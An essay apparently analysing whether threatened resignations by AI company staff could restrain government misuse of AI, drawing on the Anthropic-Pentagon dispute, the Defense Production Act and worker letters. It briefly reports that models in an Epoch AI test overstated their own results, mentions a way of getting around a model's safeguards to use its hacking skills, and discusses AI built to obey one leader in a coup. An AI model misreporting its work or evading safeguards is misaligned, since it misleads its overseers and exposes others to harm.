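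Even if the threat had been well organized, Pichai would have had a strong reason to sign. By late April he had seen the government try to bar Anthropic from dealing with any defense contractor. One court had blocked part of that punishment, and another had let the rest stand while the case went on. Turner had warned Google's lawyers in March that if the threat against Anthropic succeeded, the government could make the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. He meant this as a reason to resist, but Pichai could equally have taken it as a reason to sign.

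## Whether resignations at an AI company could check a government

When James Comey refused to certify a surveillance program in 2004, he withheld something the president himself wanted, whereas a researcher who quits Google withholds work from Google. The resignation affects the president only if Google then refuses him something he cannot easily get elsewhere. Staff at an AI company could therefore get what they want from their employer without restraining the government.

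### How the threat would have to work

For resignations at an AI company to check a government, more conditions would have to be met than at the Justice Department. There, enough officials had to be ready to leave, the president had to learn of it in time, and he had to decide that he needed them more than he needed the order.

1. The government asks the company for something that staff consider abusive, such as unrestricted use of a model for surveillance.
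2. Staff find out before the company agrees.
3. Enough people who are hard to replace tell the company's leaders that they will leave.
4. The leaders decide that losing them would be worse than losing the contract and angering the government.
5. The company refuses, and holds out against whatever the government does next.
6. The government cannot find a good enough substitute before it needs one.

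A threat to resign can be fairly strong at every step and still be weak overall. If each of steps 2 to 6 independently had a 70% chance of going the staff's way, all five would do so only about 17% of the time. The 70% is made up for illustration, and the steps do affect one another, since leaders who know that no rival can match their model will hold out longer.

Officials also differ from AI staff in that they withhold authority, which a president cannot stockpile. In the surveillance dispute, for example, the White House wanted a new certification every few weeks. AI staff withhold labor, but a model they have already trained can still be used after they resign.

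One difference favors the companies. The president cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, who can therefore refuse and stay in the post.

### Who would threaten whom

| Threat | What the target would lose | What would still have to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's leaders threaten the government | The leaders' skill and cooperation | The board fails to find successors who will comply |
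| Staff threaten their own leaders | The people who would build the next model | The leaders refuse the government and survive its response |
| Staff at several companies threaten all their leaders at once | The next model from every major supplier | Most of the companies refuse, and no existing model will do the job |

Resigning is usually a weaker move for a company's leaders than refusing the government's demands. If Anthropic's leaders had resigned over the Pentagon's terms instead of rejecting them, the board could have appointed someone who would sign. A threat to resign makes more sense when the leaders are about to lose control anyway, because the board is overruling them or a court has ordered the company to comply. They could then warn the government that it would get the company without the people who made it valuable.

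AI executives have shown little interest in fighting the government. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls, which President Trump also signed. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticizes the commitment for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Executives who have obtained terms like these have much to lose by confronting the president.

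Employees can sway their own leaders by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But OpenAI's directors could end that crisis by giving up their seats and reinstating Sam Altman. A chief executive who received a similar letter over a Pentagon contract would have to defy the government to meet the employees' demands, and would know what happened to Anthropic.

A resignation threat across several companies would make it harder for a government to turn to a rival, and employees have taken steps towards one. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that in early 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter declared "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open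 letter*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined a separate open letter about the dispute. Nothing reported about either letter suggests that the signers promised to resign, and OpenAI and Google both made deals with the Pentagon.

The companies themselves would take a legal risk by refusing together. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it agreed to do within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott broke antitrust law because independent competitors had combined to raise their own prices. AI companies that refused on principle could argue that their case was different, but their lawyers would still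 worry about the ruling. The boycott also shows that a government can give way quickly when it needs particular people's work every day and cannot replace them.

### What the government would lose, and when

The Pentagon does not need Anthropic's researchers day to day. Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude after delivering it, so the department could have kept using that copy even if the company's whole staff had resigned the next day.

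The harm to the government would come later. Nobody who knew the model well would be left to fix its faults or adapt it to new systems, and the next version would be late or worse. AI improves so quickly that an old model soon falls far behind the best. But a government may not need the best model to search its citizens' location records, and an old model that can do this now will still be able to do it next year.

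When Pete Hegseth cut Anthropic off, he said it would keep serving the department for up to six months, which suggests roughly how long the Pentagon thought it needed to change suppliers. A threat to resign would have the most force if the government urgently needed new work during that time, and little if it already had a working model and another supplier on the way.

The Pentagon has plenty of suppliers. It named eight companies in its agreements of May 2026. If staff at each company had a 90% chance of getting their employer to refuse, and the companies decided independently, there would still be a 57% chance that at least one would agree. The same arithmetic helps a president looking for a willing successor among senior lawyers. The government could also run a publicly downloadable model without needing anyone's consent.

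Lovely notes that after Google let its Project Maven contract lapse in 2019, the software company Palantir took over the work. The Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. Lovely still thinks one company's refusal is worthwhile, because staff at its rivals also have leverage and may follow the example. That could happen, but OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example in February 2026.

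Staff have more leverage when the government wants something that does not exist yet. Removing a model's trained reluctance to help with a task or building a system around a particular weapon takes months of skilled work, and the people asked to do it would know what it was for.

### Abuse that staff cannot see

The officials who objected in 2004 knew what the National Security Agency was collecting. Most AI staff would know much less, because their companies often cannot see how the military uses a model.

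Staff therefore have to object to the wording of a contract before anyone has misused the model, as Alex Turner did at Google in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. That case is harder to make to colleagues, because managers can answer that nobody intends to misuse the model, and they may be right. Comey and Jack Goldsmith could point to a program that was already running and a statute it appeared to break.

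After a company signs a government contract, a few employees with security clearances may help run the model and may notice misuse. They could tell their superiors, but they could be prosecuted for describing it to colleagues without clearances, so a threat of mass resignation could hardly spread beyond them. Comey's group was also small and bound by secrecy, but a president can do without a dozen support engineers much more easily than without the director of the FBI.

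Google employees might still see the government's requests to adjust safety settings and filters, because somebody at the company will have to handle them. Employees would learn more about the government's plans from a request to switch off a filter against surveillance than from the phrase "any lawful government purpose".

### What the state can force a company to do

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates two powers. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and regularly does. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can allocate the company's services on conditions the president sets. Presidents have barely used the allocation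 power since the Korean War, and its limits are unclear.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the outcome would depend on what the government demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without Anthropic's usage limits, it would argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't sell that product to anyone. Rozenshtein considers the question close but thinks the law's broad wording may favor the government. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like a demand for a new product. By default, a federal regulation lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply, and a court might also ask whether forced retraining violates the company's freedom of speech. An expert interviewed for Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that the government had never used the Act to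 make a company produce something deemed unsafe.

A company that defied a formal order would risk criminal penalties. It would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. The government may not need to issue an order at all, because the possibility of one can be enough to change a company's mind. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. They seem to have survived in some form, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* described plans in October to use the Act to increase fuel production.

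None of this compels individual employees to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. The original Act included a power to settle labor disputes, but Congress let it lapse in 1953 along with the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The nearest historical test came in April 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them, and the steelworkers walked out.

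Resignations can therefore obstruct a government even after a court overrides a company's refusal, because the company will struggle to retrain its model if the people who know how have left. In 2016, when the FBI was asking courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, Markoff, Benner and Chen reported in The New York Times that some Apple engineers were saying they might refuse the work or quit. Nobody found out whether they meant it, because the government again found another supplier. The FBI got into the phone at the center of the dispute with help from outside Apple and dropped that case.

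### The export order of June 2026

The government can also stop an AI company from selling its models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

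The government was apparently concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards to use its hacking skills. Anthropic replied that the examples it had seen were minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. For years it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

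Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, but nothing public proves that. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reported that the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the limits on Mythos 5 on June 26, then ended the whole order on June 30.

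Whatever its motive, the order showed that the government could remove a company's best products from the market in an evening, long before any court ruled. Company leaders have to consider that risk when deciding whether to back their staff against the government. The order also showed that foreign employees are especially vulnerable. The government can bar them from working on their own models, and those on work visas may have to leave the country if they resign.

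### If AI does the researchers' work

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes a more lasting threat to this check. So far, anyone seizing power illegally has needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. If its developers built it to obey one leader, openly or in secret, that leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

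An AI model may be able to draft a legal opinion or an indictment, but the law still requires a human officeholder to sign it. AI researchers have no comparable legal role, so if a company can get the same work from its models, its researchers have nothing left to withhold by resigning.

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, this is changing fast. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a post that September on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

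The code figure is weaker evidence that engineers can be replaced than it seems, because they are still needed to direct and review what Claude writes, which now takes up more of their time. The research figure is more worrying for anyone who hopes to use a threat to resign. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work, but the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months and could pass half quite soon.

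Inventing new methods seems to depend more on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether two models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. Although this was one task and companies have since released stronger models, it is still the best available evidence that a company could not yet carry on as before without its leading researchers.

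AI companies evidently value top researchers highly, judging by what they pay them. Some of the most sought-after have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. These researchers can also criticize their employers in public with unusual freedom. Axios saw their influence in OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for another $25 million in political spending.

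Lovely concludes that AI workers' power is near its peak and that they should use it while they can. This is probably right for most engineers, but the top researchers' leverage could rise further before it disappears. If models do most of the work and 30 people supervise what 1,000 used to do, each of the 30 matters more, and 30 people can organize more easily than 1,000. But the company can also choose those 30 for their loyalty and afford to pay each a fortune to stay.

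### More than 1,100 signatures

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow automated AI development if necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the developer Simon Willison later quoted a count of 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

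The letter shows that people at rival companies can agree on a text and gather names, including those of colleagues who would be very hard to replace. A threat across companies would need the same. But these signers took little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers were also asking the government for help, which is much easier than resisting it.

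Even so, nearly a quarter of them withheld their names. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day under the title *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named and 267 anonymous entries. Some of the anonymous signers may have worked at companies that had not endorsed the letter, and others may value their privacy. More people would presumably be afraid to put their names to a letter that threatened to stop work for the Pentagon.

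The signers accepted that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals. A chief executive whose staff demand that he refuse a government contract can similarly object that a rival will take it and nothing else will change. If staff at several companies made the demand together, they would weaken that excuse.

### How far one resignation carried

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

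An official who resigned in protest in 1973 needed newspapers and television to reach so many people. Coxon reached them by himself, though he was not a chief executive or a famous scientist. His reach suggests that a company could not lose 50 researchers who all gave the same reason for leaving without the public noticing.

The attention did not give Coxon leverage over Anthropic, because he had set no condition for staying that the company could meet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which he did that month with Representative Greg Casar. But Sanders had already been calling for regulation, and the bill had not become law by late November. Coxon was also objecting to what AI companies were doing. He could not have spoken as freely if he had resigned over a secret government program.

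### What might make a threat stronger

For AI staff, as for officials, a pledge to resign only if enough others do would remove the danger of leaving alone. AI staff cannot see classified misuse, so their pledge should depend on something they can observe, such as a contract without agreed limits or an order to retrain a model. A simple count of signatures would be misleading, because ten leading researchers may matter more than 500 other employees. The organizers could instead require a minimum number from each critical team and from each of several companies. An outside lawyer could hold the names until enough people had signed.

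The obvious way to break such a pledge is to pay people to stay. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to separate from Google in 2017, Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Turner feared the same tactic in 2026. A public pledge would make accepting the money more embarrassing, but a large enough offer will still tempt some people.

Employers can also punish organizers. Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel. US labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, so it may not protect the senior people whose signatures would matter most. It also may not cover objections to how a customer uses a product.

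A contractual right to refuse work would let employees object without resigning, which would help those who could not afford to quit and keep cautious people at the company. But the company could give the task to someone else. Most researchers also work on a general model that the Pentagon uses along with other customers, so someone who refused to work on a targeting system could still be improving the model it runs on. Unless nearly everyone with the necessary skills used the right at once, it would protect employees' consciences more reliably than it would restrain a government.

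Promises in contracts also need somebody to enforce them. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015, according to Lovely.

DeepMind's staff in Britain have asked for both kinds of protection. They voted to join a union in the spring of 2026 and announced their bid for recognition about a week after Google's Pentagon deal (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, an independent ethics body, and a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people.

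If Google refuses, the organizers are considering "research strikes", in which staff would keep making small updates but avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. Because AI companies depend on their staff to develop new models, this would hold back the next one while everyone kept their pay. But the organizers hope to avoid detection, and Google cannot respond to a threat it does not know about. A union could announce the strike and use it to bargain. British law generally requires a ballot first, and protects only disputes that are mainly about terms and conditions of work. A demand for a right to refuse work might qualify more easily than an objection to American policy.

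Whistleblower protection would help with secrecy. In 2024, The Hill reported that current and former AI employees had called for it, writing that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Their argument assumes that the company is the wrongdoer and the government might correct it. If the government is misusing a model, an employee needs a channel that the president does not control, such as a congressional committee whose members have the right clearances. A single credible report to such a committee might do more than many resignations by employees who could not say what they had seen.

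### When the most cautious people leave first

All these measures depend on people willing to use them, and those people may already have left. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 can no longer join a later threat to resign there. Nor can Coxon at Anthropic, whatever his resignation achieved in public.

Departures from AI companies have one possible advantage over departures from government. Researchers who leave an AI company can start a competitor, while officials who leave the Justice Department cannot start another one. Amodei and his co-founders quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Five years later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI made a deal. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have persuaded it to refuse, or its other leaders might have overruled them. Leaving gave them a company of their own that could refuse, but the Pentagon could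 still buy from OpenAI.
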